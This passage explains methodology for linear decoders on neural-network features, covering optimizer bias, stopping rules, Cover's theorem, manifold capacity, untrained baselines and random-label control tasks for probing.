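Changing the optimizer can also change the direction the weights approach during training. Gradient descent maximizes the smallest margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weight vector. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, when each step uses the whole training set, instead maximizes the smallest margin relative to the largest absolute weight, which favours spreading weight over many features.

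*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that even this depends on when training stops. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the slope's size plus a small constant, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. While the slopes are much larger than the constant, the decoder approaches Adam's own maximum-margin direction. Once they are much smaller, the steps resemble those of gradient descent, and the decoder slowly turns towards the ordinary maximum-margin direction. Most of this turn happens very late in training. The time it takes grows as a power of 1/constant if the learning rate falls as 1/√t, and exponentially if it falls as 1/t. By then the decoder has long classified every training example correctly, but the turn can still raise or lower its accuracy on new examples, depending on the data.

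Most decoders are trained on batches, for which the theory is less complete. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes datasets on which Adam with one example per step reaches the same direction as gradient descent. Two decoders with perfect training accuracy can thus have different boundaries because they differ in optimizer, batch size or stopping time.

### What a loss threshold of 0.0001 requires

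The CORnet-S recipe stops training when the loss reaches 0.0001 or after 40 epochs. With two classes, a loss of 0.0001 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999 for the correct class and a margin of ln(0.9999/0.0001), or about 9.2, although any margin above zero gives a correct prediction.

If the classes overlap in the training set, the decoder cannot reach this threshold, because any choice of weights leaves at least one image on the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The decoder gives that image's true class a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total loss. With n training images, the average loss is at least 0.693/n, which is above 0.0001 for any training set of fewer than 6,931 images. The CORnet-S decoders trained on about 1,186 images, so a single misclassified image would keep the average above 0.00058, and the cap would end the run. The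 loss could still reach the threshold if the software checked it on one batch instead of the whole training set, since a batch might contain only easy images.

If the training classes are linearly separable, an unpenalized decoder eventually reaches any loss threshold above zero, whatever the labels mean. With enough features, even random labels are separable. The number of steps depends on the scale of the features. From the one-feature formula, reaching a loss of 0.0001 takes about 10,000/(ηa²) steps. The table uses a learning rate η of 0.1 and one step per epoch.

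| Feature value for the two classes | Epochs until all images are correct | Epochs until the loss is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 1 | About 10 million |
| ±1 | 1 | About 100,000 |
| ±10 | 1 | About 1,000 |

All three features separate the classes perfectly, and the decoders classify every image correctly after one step. A cap of 40 epochs would stop all three runs before they reached the threshold, while a cap of 5,000 would stop only the first two, and the third would end at the threshold. Multiplying the learning rate by ten has the same effect as multiplying the squared size of the feature by ten. Under the combined rule, decoders for some networks therefore train for a fixed number of epochs, while others train until they reach a set confidence, and this difference need not reflect how well the networks separate the classes.

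Feature scale matters less under Adam, which moves each weight by about the learning rate per step as long as the slopes are much larger than Adam's small constant. In the worked example, the best weight on x2 is about 9.6, which Adam could reach in roughly 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, whereas gradient descent needs thousands. The feature's size still affects how much each step changes the score, but in proportion to the size rather than its square.

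An L2 penalty can put the threshold out of reach even on separable data. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, study this case, in which the best weights are finite. In the one-feature example, the weights settle where the pull of the loss equals the pull of the penalty:

a²/(1 + e^m) = αm.

The margin can reach 9.2 only if the penalty α is below about 0.000011 × a². With a feature value of 10 and the CORnet-S penalty of 0.463, the loss would settle near 0.019, almost 200 times the threshold of 0.0001. Reaching the threshold with that penalty would take a feature value of about 200. These figures assume two classes and the (α/2) form of the penalty, so they do not carry over exactly to the CORnet-S decoders, but they suggest that the threshold in that recipe may rarely have ended a run.

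A penalty also shortens the time to convergence, because it adds α to the curvature of the loss in every direction, which speeds up the slowest directions most. Wu, Marion and Bartlett report that the number of small steps needed to converge is roughly proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. With larger steps, the number can be roughly proportional to the square root of the condition number, but the loss then rises and falls during training. A patience rule based on the training loss could stop the run during a temporary rise.

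### When stopping early improves accuracy

Longer training is not always better, because low-variance directions can hold noise as well as class information. For squared loss, Ali and colleagues give the expected error in the weight along each direction. In the notation used here, with β as the true weight, σ² as the variance of the noise in the labels and n as the number of training examples, it is

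β² exp(−2ηλt) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−ηλt))²/λ.

The first term is the part of the true weight that the decoder has not yet learned, and it shrinks with training. The second is the noise that the decoder has fitted, and it grows towards σ²/(nλ), which is largest where the variance λ is smallest. Fitting a direction completely reduces the error if λβ² is greater than σ²/n, meaning that the direction's contribution to the labels is larger than the noise per example.

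In the worked example, λβ² for the slow direction is 0.86, while the best decoder leaves a variance of only 0.038 unexplained, so learning that direction improves the decoder even with a handful of images. If x2 had held no class information, λβ² would have been close to zero, and stopping at epoch 40 would have kept the decoder from fitting noise. A researcher cannot determine which case applies from the variance of a direction alone.

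For cross-entropy, Wu and colleagues' study of logistic regression shows that early stopping can make a large difference when the labels are noisy and the features outnumber the examples. With that many features, the training data are separable even though the underlying classes overlap. If training never stops, the decoder keeps growing more confident, even about new examples it misclassifies, so its loss on new data grows without limit. With a well-chosen stopping time, its probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. Accuracy can also suffer without early stopping, because for some problems of this kind, a decoder that classifies every training example correctly needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error, while one stopped early needs only polynomially many.

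The proof shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it, because the stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues also note that earlier results for classes without label noise show no such benefit from early stopping. Well-separated object classes with clean labels are closer to that case, although a layer with many more features than training images could still cause problems.

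Researchers usually use validation data to decide when to stop training, and the stopping point can depend on which measure they track. Soudry and colleagues point out that if the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation image, the validation loss eventually grows like log t, because the decoder's confidence in the wrong class keeps increasing. Accuracy may still improve during this time. They trained a whole convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise tracking validation error rather than validation loss or a plateau in the training loss. Chou and colleagues used a patience of 3 on validation loss, which could stop a decoder while its accuracy was still rising.

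The experiment trained a full network, whose features kept changing, so it illustrates the divergence but doesn't show how large it would be for a decoder on frozen features. Validation error can stay flat for many epochs while the decoder slowly learns a low-variance direction, because the error changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary.

Another option is to train every decoder to convergence and control overfitting with an explicit penalty. Lehmann and colleagues do this with L-BFGS, a curvature-based optimizer whose speed depends much less on the variance of the features along each direction. For their main comparison, they fit a decoder at each of 40 penalty strengths, choose the strength on validation data and refit on the training and validation images together. The penalty replaces the limit on overfitting that an epoch cap imposes as a side effect, and there is no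 learning rate to choose.

The method is also fast when the features are already stored. In a test on two networks and five datasets, Lehmann and colleagues needed 1.4 minutes for 80 fits with L-BFGS. A search with Adam took 72.5 minutes for 960 fits, because it had to try 12 learning rates for each penalty. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 80.0% with L-BFGS and 79.7% with Adam.

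## Why fitting the training examples proves little

A decoder with many features and few training images can usually separate the images perfectly, whatever their labels are, so a low training loss is no evidence that the features hold object classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated that a decoder can usually fit arbitrary labels for up to about two images per feature. Writers usually cite the theorem from a 1965 journal article by Cover, who credits several earlier proofs and traces their method to Ludwig Schläfli in the nineteenth century.

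### Cover's count of separable labellings

Suppose there are P images with N features each, and every image gets one of two labels. There are 2^P such labellings. A labelling is linearly separable if some set of weights gives a positive score to every image with one label and a negative score to every image with the other. The theorem assumes that the images are in general position, which means that no image's list of features is a weighted sum of the lists of N − 1 or fewer other images. The number of separable labellings is then

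2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(P−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from P − 1. As long as the images are in general position, it makes no difference where they lie.

The formula can be checked by hand for four images with two features each, plotted as points at the corners of a square. The decoder's boundary is a straight line. The constant b, which lets the line lie anywhere on the plane, acts as the weight on a third feature that always equals 1, so N is 3. The formula then gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, meaning that a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. In the remaining two, one diagonal pair has one label and the other pair has the other, and no straight line can separate them.

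Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one image at a time. With three corners of the square, all 8 labellings are separable. Each can be extended to the fourth corner in at least one way, because a separating line always leaves that corner on one side. Both ways work only if a separating line can pass through the fourth corner, in which case a tiny shift of the line puts the corner on either side. Such lines can produce 6 of the 8 labellings, all except the two in which the opposite corner differs from its neighbours, so the total is 8 + 6 = 14. In general, forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the count for P + 1 images in N dimensions is the count for P images in N dimensions plus the count for P images in N − 1.

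For larger numbers, it helps to think of coin tosses. Dividing the formula by 2^P gives the share of labellings that are separable, and this share equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. With 512 features and 1,024 images, it is the probability of at most 511 heads in 1,023 tosses, which is exactly one half by symmetry. With 800 images, the average is 399.5 heads in 799 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 14. More than 511 heads would be almost eight standard deviations above average, so nearly every labelling is separable. (A decoder with a constant b has 513 dimensions, which moves the halfway point to 1,026 images.)

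For large P, Orhan approximates the share as the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (2N − P)/√P. With 512 features, the share drops from 99% at 950 images to 1% at 1,100. Cover therefore calls two patterns per weight the natural capacity of a linear classifier. If randomly labelled images arrive one at a time, a linear boundary can separate 2N of them on average before it first fails.

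### What a perfect fit leaves open

If a linear decoder with 512 features separates 800 images into two classes, it could almost certainly have done so even if the labels had been assigned by coin flips. Its training accuracy would be 100% in both cases, and its loss could fall below any positive threshold. But on new images, a decoder trained on random labels would be right only about half the time, so a held-out score can distinguish the two cases when the training loss can't.

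Cover also asked how far a perfect fit determines the label of a new image. A new image is ambiguous if one boundary that fits all the training images puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) restates his result that, for a randomly chosen separable labelling, the chance of ambiguity is the number of separable labellings in N − 1 dimensions divided by the number in N dimensions. When N is large, this chance is close to 1 up to two training images per feature, and then falls as 1/(P/N − 1). The table applies both formulas to 512 features.

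| Training images | Share of labellings that are separable | Chance that a new image is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 800 | All but about one in a quadrillion | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 97.5% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,100 | 1% | 85% |
| 2,048 | Practically none | 33% |
| 50,000 | Practically none | 1% |

A decoder may still classify an ambiguous image correctly. Cover points out that the calculation ignores that real patterns tend to cluster by category and that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both tendencies help a real decoder classify new images, but how much depends on the features, and measuring it requires testing the decoder on new images.

 

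The last row corresponds to a real decoder from *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, which studies networks pre-trained on the kind of activity that the retina produces without visual input. The decoder had 512 features and ten classes. It was trained on 50,000 images, or about 98 per feature, and scored on 10,000 others. With that many training images, separating the training set would be strong evidence that the features and labels are related, because almost no random labelling could be separated. The training score would still overestimate accuracy on new images, since a decoder can partly fit random labels even when it cannot separate them.

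Random labels are easier to fit on a small dataset. The CORnet-S decoders trained on about 1,186 images, so a layer with more than about 593 features would let them separate most random two-way labellings. Splitting one rare class from all the others is easier still. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) notes that if a small fraction f of randomly placed points has the minority label, the number of points per feature that a linear decoder can separate grows in proportion to 1/(f × |ln f|). A decoder that has to pick out one class in a hundred can therefore fit random labels on far more than two images per feature.

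### Where real features and decoders depart from the theorem

Features in a real network are correlated, and some may be exact combinations of others. Häberle and Bölcskei drop the assumption of general position and prove that if the images' feature lists span only r dimensions, the number of separable labellings is at most Cover's count for r features. If a layer has 512 features that span only 100 dimensions, the share of labellings that are separable falls to half at 200 images or fewer, not at 1,024. Counting features instead of the dimensions they span can therefore make a good fit look less informative than it is.

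Only exact dependence among the features lowers the limit, though, so a direction in which they barely vary still counts as a full dimension in the theorem, however slowly gradient descent learns to use it. The theorem shows that a separating boundary exists, but a decoder may not find it before its epoch cap, so a high training loss at the cap is weak evidence that the classes are inseparable. A low loss reached within a few epochs is somewhat better evidence of class structure than the theorem suggests, because random labels would rarely line up with the directions the decoder learns first.

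A more basic objection is that real labels are not random. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on pattern recognition, criticizes Cover's analysis for treating all labellings as equally probable and calls such theories almost useless in practice. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict how well a decoder will classify cats and dogs. It doesn't affect the argument about training loss, which depends only on the decoder's ability to fit meaningless labels equally well.

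### Reducing the number of features

Researchers can make a fit to the training examples more informative by collecting more images or giving the decoder fewer features. Alain and Bengio recommend using fewer features, partly because large networks can fit random labels on ImageNet. Some early layers of Inception v3 have more features than ImageNet has training images (about 1.28 million). If the images are in general position, a linear decoder on such a layer can fit any labelling of them.

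They suggest three remedies:

- **Random subset:** Keep a fixed random selection of the features. With 1,000 features, ImageNet supplies about 1,280 images per feature.
- **Learned projection:** Train a mapping from the features to a smaller number of dimensions. Alain and Bengio think this is probably worse than it sounds, because the mapping can take up more storage than the decoder itself.
- **Pooling:** Reduce each channel to one number, as in the ResNet-50 decoders. In the network's first blocks, this cuts 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 features to 256.

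Each remedy can also remove class information. Pooling discards where in the image a feature occurred, and a random subset omits all the other features. In the Inception v3 experiment, 13 of the 17 decoders drew on layers with more than 100,000 features, so a subset of 1,000 was less than 1% of the layer, and only 0.2% of the largest, which had 426,320. The same subset size was a quarter of the smallest layer, which had about 4,000. A low score after such a reduction may come from the reduction rather than from the layer. Repeating the decoding with several random subsets of different sizes, and several of the same size, would show how much the score depends on the subset.

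### From single images to object manifolds

Cover's theorem treats each image as a separate point with its own label. In object recognition, all views of a dog should get the same label, whatever its position, size or lighting. Neuroscientists use the term "object manifold" for the set of a network's responses to all views of one object, or to all images of one class. Chung and colleagues asked how many manifolds a linear boundary can separate when each manifold as a whole gets a random label. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio of manifolds to features at which such a boundary usually exists.

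Two extreme cases set limits on the capacity P/N, where P is the number of objects and N is the number of features. If every view of an object produces the same response, each manifold is a single point and the capacity is 2, as in Cover's theorem. At the other extreme, the responses to each object vary without limit along D directions. The boundary must then run parallel to those directions, or it would cut through the object. P objects use up PD dimensions, which leaves N − PD dimensions for separating P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of P/N = 2/(1 + 2D). With 512 features and D = 10, a decoder could separate about 49 objects, compared with 1,024 single points.

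Real manifolds lie between these extremes. Chung and colleagues describe them by their anchor points, the points on each manifold that determine the best boundary. A manifold's anchor point changes with the labels and with the positions of the other manifolds. How far its anchor points spread, relative to the distance between manifolds, gives an effective radius, and the number of directions they spread in gives an effective dimension. Manifolds with a small radius and few dimensions are easier to separate.

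*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) measured these quantities in AlexNet, an image network trained on ImageNet, using the images that scored highest for each class and averaging over five selections of 50 classes. From the pixels to the last feature layer, the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8, and the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20. Capacity is approximately (1 + 1/radius²)/dimension, according to the paper by Chou and colleagues, so these figures imply a rise from roughly 0.02 to 0.13. The same architecture with random weights showed very little improvement from layer to layer, so most of the rise came from training.

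### What manifold capacity adds to a decoder's accuracy

Two networks can both reach perfect accuracy with very different features. To compare them, Chou and colleagues project the features onto randomly chosen directions, give the classes random two-way labels and find the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes usually remain separable. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), which studies sudden late improvements in how networks generalize, defines capacity as the number of manifolds (here, one per class) divided by this critical number of dimensions. Suppose ten classes remain separable in 20 dimensions in one network but need 50 in another. Their capacities are 0.5 and 0.2, even if a decoder with all 512 features classifies every image correctly in both.

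Capacity can also show whether training changed the features. Chou and colleagues trained networks in settings ranging from "lazy", where the internal weights barely change, to "rich", where they change substantially. Test accuracy rose in both cases, because a network can improve by adjusting mainly its final readout. The richer the training, the more capacity rose. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off early while the geometry of the classes went through at least four more stages of change.

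They trained the CIFAR-100 decoders with early stopping. When the original training on CIFAR-10 was extremely rich, the decoders' accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped sharply, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained high. Stopping the decoders too early could have caused this drop. But capacity also fell, and it is calculated by solving an optimization problem directly, with no epoch cap or patience. This makes it more likely that the features had become worse for the new classes. The geometry of the manifolds also suggests how the features became worse. Their radius grew in VGG-11, and their dimension grew in ResNet-18.

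Capacity measures whether a boundary can separate the sampled images, not whether that boundary works on new ones, so it cannot replace a held-out score. It also depends on the number of images per class. Cohen and colleagues show that if each class consists of M unrelated points, capacity is 2/M, so adding images lowers it even when the network is the same. They therefore compare each measurement with the value for unrelated points. In AlexNet, capacity rose from that value at the pixels to about ten times that value in the last layers.

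Researchers have since extended the method beyond object classes. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) adapts capacity to continuous quantities, and *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how the separability of concepts changes while a language model works through a problem.

Others use the geometry as a training goal. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (Zhang, Heeger and Martiniani, 2025) trains a network without labels by treating the altered versions of each image as a small manifold and pushing overlapping manifolds apart. An earlier method maximizes manifold capacity itself. Zhang and colleagues still froze their network and trained a linear decoder on it to compare it with others, using 100 epochs for the full ImageNet and 200 for a 100-class subset. They report the best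 result to date on the subset.

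## Comparisons with untrained networks and random labels

A good held-out score shows that the decoder did more than memorize its training images, but the network may still not have learned object classes. The architecture may make the classes readable before the network is trained, or the decoder may recognize individual objects and remember a label for each. Researchers test the first possibility by decoding from the same architecture with random weights, and the second by training the decoder on randomly assigned labels.

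### Why random layers help a linear decoder

Alain and Bengio placed linear decoders before and after almost every operation in a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They stopped training the decoders early, using a validation set of 10,000 images. When the network was untrained and its weights were still random, the decoders' test error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its layers. The largest drop came at the first ReLU, an operation that sets negative activations to zero.

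The ReLU matters because it is not linear. Without it, a linear decoder would compute weighted sums of the convolution's outputs, which are themselves weighted sums of pixels, so a linear decoder on the pixels could compute the same thing directly. For example, suppose each image is a single number x, which is near −1 or +1 for one class and near 0 for the other. No cutoff on x separates the classes. Two random filters with weights of opposite sign, each followed by a ReLU, produce max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Their sum is about 1 for the first class and about 0 for the second, so a linear decoder can separate them. A random layer with many filters provides many such features, and the decoder learns which ones help.

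The effect also appears on harder images, though it is weaker. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier trained on the roughly 150,000 raw pixel values of ImageNet pictures had a test accuracy of 3.4%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 10.3% with only 4,096 features from randomly initialized ResNet-18 networks, and to 12.2% with 31,568 features.

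Random weights don't remove the class information in these experiments because it comes from the images. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, instead trained a decoder to work out which digit an output neuron stands for from the network's connection weights rather than images. Accuracy was 10%, the chance level, for untrained networks, 25% for networks with standard training, and 75% for networks trained with dropout.

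### How much of a score the architecture explains

In *Hebbian Learning with Gradients*, Miconi (2021) trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 without labels, using a rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. Miconi then froze the weights and fitted a linear regression from the features to the ten classes. Linear regression has an exact solution, so these scores need not depend on a stopping rule. The revised design in the table passes on more of each layer's activity and removes 99% of possible connections between layers.

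| Network | First layer | Second layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, untrained | 43.3% | 21.1% | 10.6% |
| Original design, trained | 49.9% | 45.3% | 34.5% |
| Revised design, untrained | 52.4% | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Revised design, trained | 58.6% | 64.2% | 64.6% |

The untrained first layer of the original design reached 43%, compared with 10% for guessing, and training added less than seven points. At the final outputs, training added 24 points to the original network's score, bringing it to 34.5%, but only 8 to the revised network's, which rose from 56.3% to 64.6%. The revised network scored far higher before training than the original did after it, so its higher trained score does not show that it learned more. Points are harder to gain from a higher starting level, so these gains are not an exact measure of learning either, but they show that each architecture needs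 its own untrained baseline.

A network's untrained state is a convenient baseline. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses networks saved at epoch 0 as controls for the same architectures at epoch 20.

The baseline should also come from the same layer as the score it is compared with. *Prune and distill* (2022), which compares image networks with the visual cortex of rats, decoded object categories from a trained VGG-16 and from one with random weights. Decoding from the random network was above chance, and its accuracy stayed close to the trained network's for half of their depth. A good score in an early layer of this network is therefore weak evidence that training had an effect, while a similar score near the output would be stronger evidence.

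An untrained network's own accuracy can't replace the decoder comparison, because its output layer is random too. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked seven combinations of network and dataset from epoch 0. At that point, the networks' own accuracy was near chance in all seven, but a simple classifier on their layers did significantly better. When many of the training labels were wrong, this classifier was more accurate on some early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 than the network itself was at its best point in training. Those layers have 16,384 features, which may explain part of the result. The classifier is also quadratic, so it can use information that a linear decoder can't.

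Some benchmarks barely distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested how well image networks group genes with related functions, using microscope images of cells. Untrained vision transformers did about as well as pretrained ones, and even a single random convolutional layer was competitive. The researchers compared features by similarity, without training a decoder, so a stopping rule cannot explain the result. On ImageNet, by contrast, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier rose with depth in the pretrained networks but not in the untrained ones.

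An average over classes can also hide differences between them. When Svatko and colleagues used images of cells treated with eight compounds, untrained networks recognized some compounds almost as well as pretrained networks, but only the pretrained networks reliably recognized others. A study of object classes could likewise find that decoding depends on training for some classes and on the architecture for the rest.

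### When training makes a feature harder to read

Training can also push a decoder's score below the untrained baseline. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made artificial images with separately controlled shape, texture and colour. In one set, each image shows a large letter (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture). There were 23 shape classes and 23 texture classes, so guessing either would be right 4.3% of the time. Linear decoders on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both letters with more than 60% accuracy. For an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%.

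They then trained the networks to classify one feature, such as shape, while the others varied independently of it. The trained feature became easier to decode, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although accuracy stayed above chance. Training may therefore have partly suppressed texture even when a decoder classifies it with accuracy far above 4.3%.

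Training can suppress a feature even when that feature would have solved the network's task. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet favoured colour, which was also easier to decode before training. After training, shape was less decodable in two of the network's layers than before. A poor score can therefore mean that the network relied on another feature, even though its architecture made this one decodable before training.

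### Random labels as a test of the decoder

An untrained baseline changes the network and keeps the labels. The opposite approach keeps the network and changes the labels, to find out how much the decoder can achieve by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed it for ELMo, an early language model. They decoded parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the features of each word. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a decoder could score well by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. They measured this ability with a control task:

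1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, keeping the tags about as common as they are in real text.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for a verb, it counts as a verb everywhere.
3. Train a decoder of the same design on the same features to predict the random tags.
4. Score it on sentences outside the training set.
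5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the decoder's selectivity.

The random tags have no connection with grammar, so the decoder can only memorize the tag for each word. The memorized tags still help with new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The decoder has to guess the tags of words that were not in the training sentences.

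| Decoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the small gain on the real task could come from better memorization. Linear decoders can memorize too, since one got 71.2% of the random tags right. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the decoder with one hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

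A random-label control depends on what receives each random label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer. If each question appears only once, a decoder cannot use memorized answers on held-out questions, so it should score about 25% whatever its capacity. Selectivity then measures only how far the real score exceeds chance. Hewitt and Liang's version is more demanding because the random labels repeat, so a decoder can use memorized labels on held-out data.

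Another control replaces the features with noise. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026), which tests image networks on a small dataset, gives each image 768 random numbers as features. It measures AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear decoder scored 0.474 on the noise, but XGBoost, a nonlinear classifier, scored 0.689. XGBoost scored 0.713 on features from one network, MAE, and the paper suggests on this basis that those features hold class information that linear decoders miss. The evidence is weak, because 0.713 is only 0.024 above XGBoost's score on noise.

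### Early stopping did not prevent memorization

If memorizing took longer than learning the real task, stopping the decoder's training early would be a simple way to prevent memorization. Hewitt and Liang tested this by lowering their cap on training from 100,000 steps (about 40 epochs) to 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000 and 1,500 steps (about 0.6 of an epoch). Their default rule also halved the learning rate after each epoch that did not reach a new lowest loss on the development set (their validation data), and stopped training after four such epochs in a row.

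Neither early stopping nor dropout, then the most popular way to restrain decoders, produced decoders with both high accuracy and high selectivity. Limiting the number of training steps had little effect on selectivity in the part-of-speech task, but it made decoders with hidden layers more selective in the grammatical dependency task. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and weight decay all worked at some settings, though not over a broad range.

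A likely reason is that the decoder can memorize common words very quickly. Even 1,500 steps cover roughly 24,000 sentences, in which common words occur many times. Weight decay did help, but this difference may still be consistent with the theory that early stopping acts like an L2 penalty. The theory describes plain gradient descent on a linear decoder, while Hewitt and Liang used Adam. Their shortest run may also have restrained the weights less than their strongest penalties did. A short training run does not guarantee that a decoder has avoided memorization, although Hewitt and Liang did not test limits below 1,500 steps, and results could differ for object images.

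Selectivity can also show differences that accuracy does not. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear decoder on both layers of ELMo and on an untrained network given the same word features.

| Features | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A decoder on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate on real tags than one on the untrained network. But it is much worse at memorizing random tags, which suggests that word identity is less accessible in that layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that the decoder must therefore rely more on properties that emerged in training. This is plausible but indirect, because the control score measures how easily a decoder can use word identity, not how much the decoder for real tags used it.

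### A control task for object classes

The same idea could work for images. As an illustration with invented scores, suppose a researcher has 200 toy objects, 20 from each of ten classes, and 50 photographs of each object from different angles. The researcher trains the decoder on 40 views of every object and tests it on the other ten. In the real task, the label is the object's class. For the control task, the researcher shuffles the class labels among the 200 objects and gives each object's new label to all its views. One toy car might be labeled a cup in every photograph, and another a dog.

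A decoder that scores 92% on the real task and 88% on the control has a selectivity of 4 points. Recognizing individual objects can explain most of its real score, even if the features do not group cars together. This would be unsurprising with 512 features because, by Cover's theorem, a linear boundary can separate almost any two-way labelling of 200 points. If the control score were 30%, recognizing individual objects could not explain the 92%.

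The test views must show objects from the training set. On new objects, the control score would fall to about 10% regardless of the decoder's capacity, because nothing links a new object to a random label. The same would happen if every photograph had its own random label. Many image collections contain mostly one photograph per object, so a researcher would need to get repeated views from video frames or from several altered versions of each picture.

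Decoders can also use shortcuts other than objects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses decoders to predict which of a language model's internal states lead to success when inserted into another run. Success depends partly on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so a decoder could do well from position alone. One control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 decoders did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. In an image study where most boats appear on water, shuffling labels among images with the same background would test for a similar shortcut.

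### Can the features encode the control task?

Hewitt and Liang write that only the decoder can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) disputes this. It compares decoders with a method that puts a trained prefix before the input and lets the frozen language model GPT-2 predict the label. If accuracy on control tasks depended only on the decoding method, replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones should not change it.

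| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Decoder with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Accuracy on the random tags fell for all three methods, most of all for prompting. The methods also rank differently under the two kinds of control. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, 19.80 points, compared with 40.81 for the linear decoder. But with random weights, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns little about the real task on its own.

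Li and colleagues are right that control accuracy depends on the features as well as on the decoder. A network's features can make words easy to tell apart, and the decoder then only needs to attach a tag to each word. The network cannot contain the tag assignments themselves, because the experimenter draws them at random, independently of the network's training. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of ELMo's layers relies on this dependence on the features. Selectivity is therefore best treated as a property of a decoder and a set of features together. It estimates how much the pair could achieve by memorizing, and researchers should not use it alone to rank decoders.

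Li and colleagues also trained every method for only one epoch, so some of the drop with random weights could come from slower learning. Longer runs would show how much.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a different objection, that choosing decoders for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorizing, although memory is part of knowing a language. This is because the ideal solution to a word-level control task is a lookup table that returns each known word's tag and guesses the most common tag for other words. The paper recommends using the most accurate decoder available, because a weak one may miss information. It also calls for better measures of how easily a decoder can extract that information. Codelength is one such measure.

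This objection is weaker for object classes, because a researcher who asks whether a network groups different dogs together has reason to discount a decoder that memorizes each dog separately. But a low selectivity score does not prove that the features lack class information. Features can both distinguish individual objects and group them by class, in which case the decoder would score high on both tasks and selectivity would be low.

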